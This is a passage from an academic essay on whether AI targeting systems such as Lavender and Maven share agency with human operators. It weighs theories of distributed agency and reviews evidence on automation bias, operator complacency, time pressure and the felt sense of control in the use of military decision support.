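Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist, builds on Barad but asks questions whose answers can vary from case to case. Her work on the subject began with a Xerox photocopier. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, she recalls that Xerox advertised the machine in the early 1980s as needing only a press of its green button, while customers complained that it was too complicated. Suchman, then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, had one installed there and filmed scientists and engineers struggling with it. She concluded that people always have to work out what an unfamiliar machine is doing, and that better instructions can't remove this need. The machine had much less information than its users, because it could register only actions that changed its state, such as pressing a button, and none of their puzzled discussion.

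A targeting display may have the same limitation. If the software records only the click, its log won't show whether an officer approved a strike after a long argument with a colleague or without looking.

Suchman therefore studies how a particular arrangement, or "configuration", of people and machines divides the capacities to act, rather than asking whether the two are fundamentally the same. One case in *Agencies in Technology Design* is Dawn Goodwin's research on anaesthesia. As a patient loses consciousness, the work of keeping them alive passes gradually from their own body to an arrangement of medical staff, machines and routines, and it passes back as they wake. During the operation the patient can't speak, but their body still gives signs that the anaesthetist has to read. What each person and machine can do changes from minute to minute, although the same ones are in the room throughout.

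Suchman also looks for work that is hidden in an arrangement. In keyhole surgery, the surgeon sees inside the patient through a camera and video monitors. Margun Aanestad found that this setup works only because people who rarely get credit as designers, many of them nurses, constantly adjust it. The work behind a list of suspects is also hidden, so much of what looks like the machine's contribution comes from people elsewhere.

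The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles offers a test for what can belong to a joint system, which Latour's theory lacks. In *Unthought* (2017), Hayles describes "cognitive assemblages", in which people and technical systems pass information, interpretations and decisions to one another. One example is traffic control in Los Angeles, where sensors and computers adjust the signals, engineers watch and sometimes step in, and drivers respond. The test is cognition, which Hayles defines as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning. Cognition in this sense doesn't require consciousness, but it excludes material forces, which can have enormous effects without interpreting information.

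By this test, Maven's models are part of a cognitive assemblage, but the oxygen in the room and the Matterhorn are not. An ordinary rifle isn't a cognitive participant either, so Hayles can draw the distinction between weapons that Barad and Verbeek can't. However, the test is easy to pass. A spell checker interprets words in context, but nobody calls it the co-author of a letter. Something can contribute interpretations to a decision without being one of the parties who make it.

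### From machine autonomy to arrangements of people and machines

In *Human–machine autonomies*, Weber and Suchman (2016) examine the practices around weapons as well as the weapons themselves. They reject the view, common in debates about weapons, that machines gain the autonomy people lose. The paper traces the concept of machine autonomy from early cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication, to recent robotics. It also argues that military automation is not inevitable, because it results from practices that people can change. Weber and Suchman aim to strengthen the case against automating weapons, so a relational view of agency need not be an excuse for handing decisions to machines.

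Suchman (2016) presented the briefing paper *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* at a United Nations meeting of experts in Geneva in April 2016. She argues that autonomy is best understood as a capacity that particular configurations of people and technologies make possible, and not as something a person or a machine has individually. She applies this view to the legal rule that attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a soldier little help in deciding whether the person ahead is a combatant. The soldier has to judge the situation, which takes time, and weapons that speed up fighting reduce that time. Suchman's greatest worry is therefore that autonomous weapons could make human control impossible, not merely allow people to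 bypass it.

She also argued that nobody could turn this kind of judgement into code, because machines need unambiguous rules about when to act. This argument is weaker now that AI models can interpret images and text without a hand-written rule for each case, although that doesn't show that they can reliably identify civilians in combat. Her argument about time is unaffected, because it depends on how fast people can judge, not on what machines can do.

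Suchman says that autonomy belongs to configurations of people and machines, but also insists that human judgement is irreplaceable. These claims are consistent if we read the first as an account of what people need in order to exercise agency. In the same way, a court's rules of evidence and time for argument make it possible for a judge to reach a fair verdict, but the judge still reaches it. Read this way, Suchman's claim is weaker than the claim that the configuration is the agent.

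### Bode's spectrum

Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations, applies these ideas to the AI systems that armed forces now use. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) prefers the term "agency" to "control" because control seems to run one way, from a person to a machine, and because early debates about it focused on the last stage of an attack. American and British military documents tend to treat people and machines as separate partners with fixed strengths, so that planners can give each the tasks it does best. Bode draws on critics of this approach in systems engineering, who found that when a machine takes over a task, the human's remaining work changes and new weaknesses appear, such as lapses in vigilance.

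Bode instead describes "distributed agency", which emerges when people and machines interact. It varies along a spectrum from human agency to machine agency. Five practices, labelled P1 to P5, sit at different points on the spectrum to illustrate that some leave more room for human choice than others. Researchers could track a practice's position over time and detect changes that the loop labels don't show. For example, an army could keep an officer "in the loop" for years while the officer's real choices steadily shrank.

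The spectrum is a useful picture, but it can't yet be used as a measure because Bode doesn't specify how to place a real practice on it. As a single line, it also implies that people lose whatever agency machines gain. Bode's own discussion suggests otherwise, noting that software lets people search for patterns in more data than they could ever read. An analyst with such software may have more choices, even though the software does more of the work.

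The "machine agency" end of the line is also hard to interpret. Bode doubts that machine agency can be separated from human processes, because people design the systems, choose what they should do and label the data they learn from. If so, a practice that moves towards the machine end may be moving decisions from an operator to engineers and data workers. That shift matters a great deal for accountability, but it redistributes agency among people rather than transferring it to machines.

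Suchman's briefing treats autonomy as a threshold, which a weapon crosses when it can select and attack targets without any built-in requirement for human control. This view is compatible with the idea of a spectrum. A machine's influence on its operator can grow gradually even if a treaty has to define a point at which a weapon becomes unlawful, just as alcohol impairs drivers by degrees and the law still sets a limit.

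### Does a close connection make the machine part of the agent?

Philosophers of mind have argued over a similar question for decades. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

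Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that Clark and other defenders of the extended mind often confuse coupling with constitution. Something can affect a process, even closely and continuously, without being part of it. The metal strip in a thermostat expands and contracts with the room's temperature, but the expansion happens in the strip, not in the room.

Relational accounts of agency often make the step that Adams and Aizawa criticise. Bächle, for example, argues that because human and machine autonomy both rely on external factors, these factors constitute autonomy in practice. Even in relationships as close as Glaser's with his chamber or the surgeon's with the camera, dependence does not establish shared agency without further argument.

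Barad would say that the objection begs the question, because calling two things coupled already assumes that they are separate. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts that relations come first. Clark has a better reply, that the test depends on the role the notebook plays and not only on how closely it is connected to Otto. Clark and Chalmers set conditions for that role, and Otto meets them because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what is written in it.

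An officer comes closest to meeting these conditions when he or she accepts the software's output without checking it. The case for counting the software as part of the officer's mind is therefore strongest when the officer has least control over it. Otto and his notebook also make up one person with a larger memory, not a joint agent. If targeting software extended an officer's mind in the same way, a false entry on its list would become the officer's own false belief. This is a problem for anyone who hoped that the constitutive claim would spread responsibility beyond the officer.

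### Who can answer for reasons?

Another objection is that relational language hides an important difference between people and machines. An officer who approves a strike is an agent in the narrow sense of being able to explain and defend the decision. In the broad sense, anything that affects the outcome is an agent, including the officer, the software and the weather. Brey (2005), in *Artifacts as Social Agents*, observes that technology studies has not clearly answered whether artefacts act. One reason is that writers use "agent" in both senses. Leese and Hoijtink call technologies political agents because they affect political action, but deny that they have free will, and admit that this may seem banal.

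Most relational writers recognise the difference between people and machines. Pickering says only people have goals. Suchman thinks the idea that people and machines constitute each other was a useful corrective but now "warrants a closer look". Following Barad, she wants an account of how they shape each other that also describes the asymmetries between them. She holds that people are accountable for the results of the boundaries they draw between humans and machines.

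This fairly answers the charge that she treats people and machines as equals, but her idea of accountability differs from a court's. She writes that accountability is not a matter of "identifying authorship in any simple sense" but more about understanding who gains and who loses from an arrangement. That understanding helps a government decide whether to buy a targeting system, but it is much less useful to an investigator who needs to know who approved a particular strike and why.

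In *AI and the future of IR*, the political theorist Toni Erskine (2024) defines a moral agent as one that can deliberate, understand what it is doing and what will probably follow, evaluate its own reasons and act on the result. This definition does not require a human body. Erskine argues that states and some other formal organisations meet it, and so can have duties and deserve blame. Intelligent machines do not yet meet it, because they lack what Erskine calls "reflexive autonomy", and they remain tools of the people and states that use them.

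Erskine presents this as a conclusion about the technology of the time, which people should reassess as machines develop. AI models have since become much better at planning and at giving reasons for what they do. These abilities make the question more pressing but don't settle it, because a model can give good reasons for an action without having evaluated them as its own.

Erskine calls machines tools but does not hold the instrumental view, because she thinks AI tools already change how soldiers, citizens and states deliberate and how they see themselves as responsible agents. One danger is that people will treat a tool as a moral agent and so feel less responsible themselves. The Lavender user who said that "the machine did it coldly" may be an example.

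Under Erskine's test, the constitutive claim would have to show that people and machines, taken as a whole, can weigh reasons and revise their decisions. An agent can have parts, since an army consists of people who work within rules and chains of command. An officer and a targeting display don't pass the test as a pair, because the officer does all the evaluating. An army can pass it, because it can investigate the targeting software's mistakes, demand stronger evidence or stop using the software.

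### The power to refuse

In *Ethics and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus gives a reason to distinguish human agents from machines. His "argument from human agency" holds that killing by a person differs morally from killing by a machine because the person can still decide not to kill at the last moment. A soldier with a lawful target and a clear order may decline to shoot out of pity. When an autonomous weapon selects its target after launch, nobody makes that choice about the person it is about to kill.

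The argument depends on there being a human agent distinct from the machine, and relational critics doubt that there is one in modern warfare. A drone crew sees its target only through sensors, works with analysts and lawyers, and may rely on algorithms to pick out suspicious behaviour, so any purely human contribution is hard to find.

But Leveringhaus's argument requires only a person who can refuse, and people can do that even when they act with machines and depend on them for almost everything they know. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide what to tell his superiors. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch, so he correctly reported a false alarm.

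The refusal was Petrov's alone, even though he relied on the satellites. But his surroundings affected whether he could refuse. He had a second source of evidence and a few minutes to think. If the satellites had been connected directly to the missiles, his doubts would have made no difference. Leveringhaus should therefore also ask Suchman's question about what an arrangement makes possible, because the power to refuse is of little use to someone with no time or grounds to use it.

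### How much of the constitutive claim survives?

None of these accounts shows that a machine shares authorship of a decision with its operator. Pickering describes two-way influence, Suchman describes the conditions in which people can act, and Hayles describes how people and machines process information together. All three are compatible with the view that only the person decides. Barad's account would establish more, but only for readers who accept a general theory of reality in which every action is shared.

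A more modest version of the claim is plausible. In a case where Lavender wrongly marked a man and the Israeli military then killed him, senior officials had set the standard of evidence without knowing his name, and the software's developers had built the scoring system without choosing him. The officer who approved the strike may have known his name but not why it was on the list. Each of them made a decision and can be held responsible for it, but none of them decided that this man should die for these reasons. If anyone did, it was the military as an organisation, and the software was part of its decision procedure.

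In this version, software is part of an agent in roughly the way a rulebook or a filing system is. The organisation would decide differently without the software, and an investigator must study it to understand the decision. But as van de Poel argued about guns, a part of an agent need not have agency itself.

So a rule that puts the whole duty on the operator rests on a mistake about who acted, because it leaves out the officials, the developers and the organisation. Leaving out the machine is not part of that mistake, but it would be if a machine came to meet Erskine's conditions. A commander and a machine could then share a decision as two officers can, and each could be asked to justify it.

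## What does automation do to an operator's attention, judgement and skill?

Even if an officer alone decides on a strike, working with automation may change how well they decide. Psychologists and engineers were studying this causal claim long before armed forces used AI to find targets. Much of their early evidence comes from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where a person watches an automatic system and steps in when something goes wrong.

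### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers often automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators with whatever tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators usually still have to monitor the system and take over if it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

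Monitoring is hard because attention fades. Experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950 suggest that even highly motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

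Operators also check a system less carefully when it has worked well for a long time. Psychologists call this complacency. It is often understandable, because if a machine fails once a year, almost every check finds nothing, and people turn to something that seems more useful. Complacency is therefore a particular danger with reliable machines, and improving a machine's accuracy can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

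Taking over is hard because the operator needs an up-to-date picture of what is happening. People who run a plant by hand keep in mind what they expect it to do next. Bainbridge notes that some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been monitoring doesn't have this picture and has to act on very little information. This is the out-of-the-loop problem, and it is worst when a failure develops quickly and nobody can stop the process, as with an aircraft in flight. An officer who must approve every strike is "in the loop" in the military sense, but may be out of it in the psychologists' sense if they haven't followed the events behind a recommendation.

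The operator may also have lost the skill to take over. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new level of output with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills like this fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when an emergency calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades, because people remember best what they use often. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) includes skill decay among the risks of autonomous systems and cites a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann, which found that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills.

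That study concerns flying by hand, and analysts' ability to interpret footage may not decay in the same way. But Bainbridge also worried that later generations of operators would lack the experience of the first people to monitor automated plants, who had previously run them by hand. Similarly, an analyst who has only ever reviewed software's suggestions may never have learned to find a target without them.

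Bainbridge's most serious irony is that engineers install a computer because it makes some decisions faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure that it decides correctly. If the computer weighs more factors than the person can, and does so faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor has "an impossible task".

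This claim is too general, because checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it. A team might need days to find a missile launcher in drone footage, while an analyst could confirm in a minute that the software has identified one correctly. But to check whether a man belongs to an armed group, the analyst must review much of the evidence that the software used. The analyst also can't check what the software left out, such as a launcher in footage that it never flagged.

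Bainbridge thought that designers could reduce most of these problems if they were willing to pay for it. Operators could work by hand for part of each shift or practise on simulators. Engineers could make failures obvious and have computers make decisions with methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. For failures that unfold within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, and argued that engineers should not build the process if they can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. The most successful systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

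### Why dividing up the work doesn't solve the problem

An obvious way to divide work between people and machines is to give each task to whichever does it better. In 1951 a report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts, listed 11 statements about what people and machines each do best. For example, it rated computers above people at deductive reasoning, but noted that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning. Engineers still use versions of the "Fitts list", although machines that learn from examples now do some of the work that the report reserved for people.

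Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that no such list, however up to date, can tell designers how people and automation will work together. (The acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Like the critics Bode draws on, they object that automation changes the work left to people, who then have to adapt their skills and routines.

Suppose that software is better than analysts at spotting vehicles, and that analysts are better at judging whether a vehicle is a lawful target. Dividing the work by a Fitts list would give the spotting to the software and the judging to the analysts. But when the analysts did the spotting, they watched the same street for hours and saw who got into each vehicle and whether children were nearby, which was partly why they judged well. Under the new arrangement, they see a short clip and a score, and have to judge many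 more vehicles an hour. They may lose their advantage at judging even though neither they nor the software has become any worse at the tasks on the list.

Designers can fairly reply that they still have to decide what to automate. Dekker and Woods prefer to ask how to make people and automation "get along together", which is a good question but doesn't tell an engineer what to build. The 1951 report also recognised that maintaining human skills might matter. A list of strengths can be a reasonable starting point, but designers have to test people and machines together to see how well the combination works.

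Experiments that Bainbridge reviewed show that the effects of automation depend heavily on the situation. In one comparison, people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then also had to check the computer. In a third, people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy, which shows that pressure does not always make people defer to machines.

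### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is a more direct danger with decision support. It may lead people to make errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system gave no alert, or errors of commission, where they act on a wrong recommendation.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured errors of commission among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of each round, they had only ten seconds per image. The AI was a working model, not a simulation. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others.

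To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues compared each expert's first estimate, final estimate and AI advice:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

If an expert first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30%, their reliance score was 10 / (10 + 10), or 0.5. A score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means they adopted its answer.

| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
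|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements changed to match wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Average reliance on AI | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI made the experts more accurate on average, with or without the time limit. But one type of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so it also matters to patients whether an estimate falls on the correct side of that threshold. Rosbach and colleagues found 67 cases in which experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. Those 38 were about 7% of all the judgements the experts made with AI. The same tool can therefore reduce the average error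 and still cause more wrong decisions than it prevents at a threshold like this.

The 7% figure may be somewhat too high because the experts never judged the images a second time without AI. People estimating something by eye often give a different answer two weeks later, so some of the 38 changes may have been ordinary inconsistency that happened to match the AI's error. The effect of time pressure is easier to interpret because it compares two groups of AI-assisted judgements. Under the time limit, experts gave the AI more weight. When they accepted wrong advice, their answers were further from the truth than without the limit, though they did not accept it more often. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

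*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds per image to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

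In the easier rounds, where people could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the rates were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public, according to a statistical model. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the researchers described the source of the advice as thoroughly tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested sources.

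Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps people use AI well, though they acknowledge that their study can't prove it. Other explanations are possible. The public got only 52% of the practice images right, about the same as guessing, while the cadets got 77%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but the cadets also differed from the public in nationality and chosen career, and took the survey three years later.

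The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and interprets this as aversion to algorithms. That figure is probably misleading, because it seems to cover nearly all the easy trials with AI advice, including those in which someone's first answer was already right. In those trials the person already agreed with the AI, so keeping the same answer isn't a sign of distrust.

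Other research also suggests that automation bias depends heavily on the person and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

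These results support the causal claim, but not the idea that people simply obey machines. Wrong advice misled experts and cadets in a minority of cases, and the size of the effect varied with time, effort, experience and what people believed about the system. A small percentage can still matter a great deal in war. If reviewers accepted 8% of 1,000 wrong recommendations from software, they would let 80 mistakes through.

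The rate among targeting officers could well be higher than in these experiments. Kahn and colleagues made participants commit to an answer before they saw the advice, and the pathologists had already judged each image once. A Maven user sees the yellow box before forming a view. Armies could copy the experiments by hiding a system's score until an analyst has recorded a judgement, although this would lose some of the time the software saves.

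### Does speed make control impossible?

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, gave an early version of the argument about time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned that if a machine handles information faster than people can, "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". He compared this to driving a car that hits a wall before the driver can react. People who can stop a machine might still lack the information they need to decide whether to stop it, so an off switch gives them control only if they can tell in time that something is going wrong.

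In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, the political theorist Elke Schwarz applies the warning to weapons that use AI. Schwarz rejects the instrumental view and uses Hayles's idea of a cognitive assemblage to describe operators and weapons. Like Battaglia, Schwarz draws on guidance control, and stresses that a responsible person must know enough to foresee the likely outcome. Schwarz argues that AI-enabled weapons undermine this control by limiting how operators think, what they know and how much time they have.

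The cognitive limit arises because people deliberate about unusual or weighty decisions but handle routine ones automatically. Automatic reasoning is quicker because it ignores doubts and missing evidence. Schwarz argues that fast, highly automated systems encourage automatic reasoning even when someone's life is at stake. People also tend to treat an opaque machine as an expert with reasons of its own.

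Schwarz goes too far in saying that outcomes are "invariably skewed in favour of machine decisions". The pathologists gave their own estimates slightly more weight than the AI's, and the cadets usually kept their first answer when the AI was wrong. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might overcome the cognitive limit, but adds that frequent software updates can leave operators with an outdated idea of how a system behaves. This is a good objection to relying on training alone, though an army could retrain its operators after each major update or update less often.

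Operators often can't know why a system recommended something. In one of Schwarz's examples, a neural network that seemed able to tell wolves from dogs was detecting snow in the background. Schwarz contrasts software with a human commander. An officer who receives a suspicious order may know the commander's record and prejudices, and so have grounds to question it, but may have no idea that an AI model performs badly on people with darker skin.

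But people can control things without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown whom they help and harm. Likewise, an operator needs to know when a system tends to fail more than how it calculates each answer. Tests can provide that knowledge if the conditions of use resemble those of the test. War makes this difficult, since enemies disguise themselves and change their behaviour once they learn what a system looks for. Schwarz's argument is therefore strongest for new or rapidly changing battlefields, and weaker when an army uses a system against a narrow class of targets in conditions where it has tested the system thoroughly.

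Only the temporal limit can make a form of control strictly impossible. Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships against incoming missiles, can finish its task within seconds, so nobody can think carefully about each shot. People can still control whether the gun is switched on, where and for how long. Decisions about names on a target list are less urgent and can often wait until an analyst has read the file.

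Schwarz would answer that armed forces buy AI to act faster, so they will always be tempted to use up whatever time it saves. This prediction about military incentives is plausible, but it means that armies may choose not to keep control, and a rule can restrict that choice. Schwarz's conclusion is also more cautious than parts of the argument. Schwarz answers "I am doubtful" when asked whether people can keep enough control for a morally meaningful decision, and says that nobody can ensure the conditions for moral agency with these weapons. The argument shows that control is hard in general, and impossible for an operator who has only a few seconds and no evidence apart from the machine's output.

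Schwarz also fears a moral version of skill decay, in which people who leave lethal decisions to machines lose the capacity to make them. This could happen, since judgement improves with practice in other areas. But Schwarz offers no measurement comparable to the evidence on pilots' flying skills.

### The FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator

The same conflict between speed and careful judgement arises in the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project to combine combat aircraft with supporting drones. Researchers proposed an "Ethical AI Demonstrator" so that soldiers could try using AI in the targeting process under realistic stress. They wanted to ensure that human decision-makers always have the better information and the final choice.

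Hälterlein and Weber, in *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages*, analyse a screenshot of the demonstrator's interface and the accompanying scenario. They identify a trade-off between effectiveness and responsibility, since the system is most useful when it acts quickly, while a responsible decision takes time. They also argue that users can't trace how the system reaches its results and are likely to favour its recommendations. They conclude that effective human control isn't feasible unless the military gives up the time that automation saves.

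A screenshot is good evidence of what a user can see and choose, and of what the designers thought a user needed, but it can't show how often users would accept a wrong recommendation. Researchers could use the demonstrator to help answer that question by inserting errors into the scenario, as Kahn and colleagues did with aircraft, and varying how long soldiers have to decide.

Hälterlein and Weber also make the constitutive claim that people and machines generate agency together. Their criticisms of the interface don't depend on this claim, because a user who can't trace a recommendation has a problem whether or not the software is part of the agent.

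In *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act*, an Ethik und Militär interview about FCAS, a defender of its automation dislikes the word "autonomy" and asks whether anyone would call a coffee machine autonomous. The defender argues that people merely outsource some of their natural abilities, including perception and decision-making, to machines, and that machines don't build themselves in ways people can't control. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that a machine will escape its makers, but it doesn't address Hälterlein and Weber's worry that a user will have too little time and information, which could easily happen even when the machine works exactly as intended.

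Hälterlein and Weber's conclusion is conditional, so designers could still slow the system to a pace that users can follow, as Bainbridge recommended in 1983. An air force that expects its opponents to act faster may refuse to do this, choosing speed over control.

### Were the officers in Gaza showing automation bias?

The reports about Lavender are the best-known military account of people approving a machine's recommendations with little thought. They rest mainly on what six officers told Yuval Abraham, including the description of 20-second approvals. The Israeli military has responded that its rules require independent checks.

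Kahn and colleagues also doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide. They call this "likely incorrect" and cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin. They say the use of Lavender instead reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept under Israel's rules of engagement.

These accounts conflict less than they first appear to. The military's statement describes what analysts must do, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did, so both could be accurate if some people didn't follow the rules. Practice may also have varied between units or during the war. Records of how long officers spent on each name and how often they rejected one would be much better evidence than either side's description.

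Even if the officer's figure of 20 seconds is accurate, it doesn't show that automation bias was the cause. The officers may not have trusted Lavender too much, since by their own account they knew it was wrong about one person in ten. If their superiors also knew this and still accepted a minimal check, the officers were carrying out a policy. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction in general terms. When an organisation's procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the cause lies in decisions made higher up, not in the operator's psychology.

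Both causes may have operated at once. On the reported figures, an officer who approved every name without looking would have been right nine times out of ten. At 50 names a day, that officer would have approved about five wrong ones, and might never have found out about them. People tend to become complacent when a system usually works and its failures are hard to see. They also have little chance to improve their judgement if they don't find out when they were wrong.

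An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving officers the same files and the same 20 seconds, but telling half of them that a human analyst had compiled the list. If those officers checked the list just as briefly, the time limit would be a more likely cause than trust in machines. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' study changed their answers about equally often for AI and human advice, which suggests that officers might well check both lists equally briefly.

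The remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is automation bias, it would help to provide training, displays that show the evidence before the score, and regular feedback about mistakes. These would do little for an officer whose superiors had decided that 20 seconds was enough.

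## Can the human share in a joint decision be felt or measured?

When a Lavender user claimed to have "zero added-value as a human", the remark expressed both a feeling and a claim about influence, that much the same strikes would have gone ahead without that officer. The two can differ, since someone may feel like a bystander while regularly stopping bad strikes, or feel in command while approving whatever the software proposes. Psychologists have tried to measure the feeling, and two engineers have proposed a formula for the influence.

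### Measuring a feeling of control

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing an outcome by one's own action. It can be mistaken, as when gamblers bet more if they start the bet themselves, although the odds stay the same. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) mentions this example. The paper also distinguishes the feeling of agency, which people have without reflection while they act, from the judgement of agency, which they form afterwards by asking themselves who caused what.

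Researchers can measure the judgement by asking people to rate how far they caused an outcome. But people may give the rating they think they ought to give. An officer, for example, might claim full responsibility because officers are supposed to accept it.

Researchers have to measure the feeling indirectly. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and colleagues found that when people deliberately cause an event, such as a tone that follows a key press, the action and the event seem closer together in time than they really are. When the movement was involuntary, the two seemed further apart. Haggard called the shortening "intentional binding", and many psychologists treat it as a sign that someone feels they caused the event. The simplest way to measure it is to ask people to estimate the interval. If a tone comes 500 milliseconds after a key press and someone estimates 400, the interval has shrunk by 100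 milliseconds. Researchers then change the task and check whether the estimates grow or shrink.

### An autopilot at four levels

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied this method to automation. They recruited 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in controlling aircraft. Each participant watched a simulated plane follow its route. When another aircraft appeared on the route, the system circled it in red, and either the participant or the system had to change the plane's heading. The system detected the conflict at all four levels of automation, but did a different amount of the remaining work at each level.

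| Automation level | Chooses the new heading | Sets it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| Full automatic control | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

A message then showed whether the manoeuvre had worked. It appeared 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds after the button press, and participants estimated the delay on a scale from zero to three seconds. Under full automatic control they had no button to press, so they judged the delay from a green light and a sound that marked when the autopilot engaged the new heading. Everyone did nine trials at each level and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

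With each step up in automation, the estimated delays grew longer and the ratings fell. The two measures were closely related, with an average within-person correlation of −0.84. The effect on time estimates appeared at the two longer delays but not at 750 milliseconds.

At the first three levels, participants ended every trial with the same button press, and the interval they judged began only then. They still judged the interval longer if the autopilot had chosen or set the heading beforehand. Berberian and colleagues infer that the sense of having caused a result depends partly on choosing and planning the action, as well as carrying it out. This would matter for a Maven user, who gives the order to strike but may not have found the target.

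The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Each person's correlation is calculated from only four points, one per level of automation, and any two things that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly across so few levels. The result shows that automation affected both measures, but not that they measure the same thing.

### Giving an order to a computer

In Berberian's task the participant's button press took effect directly. Didion and colleagues studied the increasingly common case in which a person gives a computer an instruction and leaves it to act. In the second of their two online experiments, participants pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and a game character moved that way to win or lose points. In some blocks participants chose the direction with an arrow key, and in others they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.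 The analysis included data from 47 people.

Participants underestimated the interval between their key press and the computer's voice, but not the interval between the voice and the character's movement. Choosing the direction made no difference to either estimate. However, people who had chosen the direction mostly said that they had caused the movement, while people who had pressed the space bar mostly said that they had not.

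Didion and colleagues conclude that designers who want users to take responsibility can't rely on an instinctive feeling and should prompt users to reflect. The advice is sensible, but the timing result supports it less firmly than they suggest. The second interval began with the computer's voice, so it tested whether the voice and the movement seemed close together. Participants did not estimate the time from their own key press to the movement, which would show whether they felt they had caused the movement.

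The judgements, however, were correct. Someone who chooses "left" and sees the character go left did cause the movement. If the feeling was missing, then people can influence a result without feeling that they did.

### Cadets as drone operators

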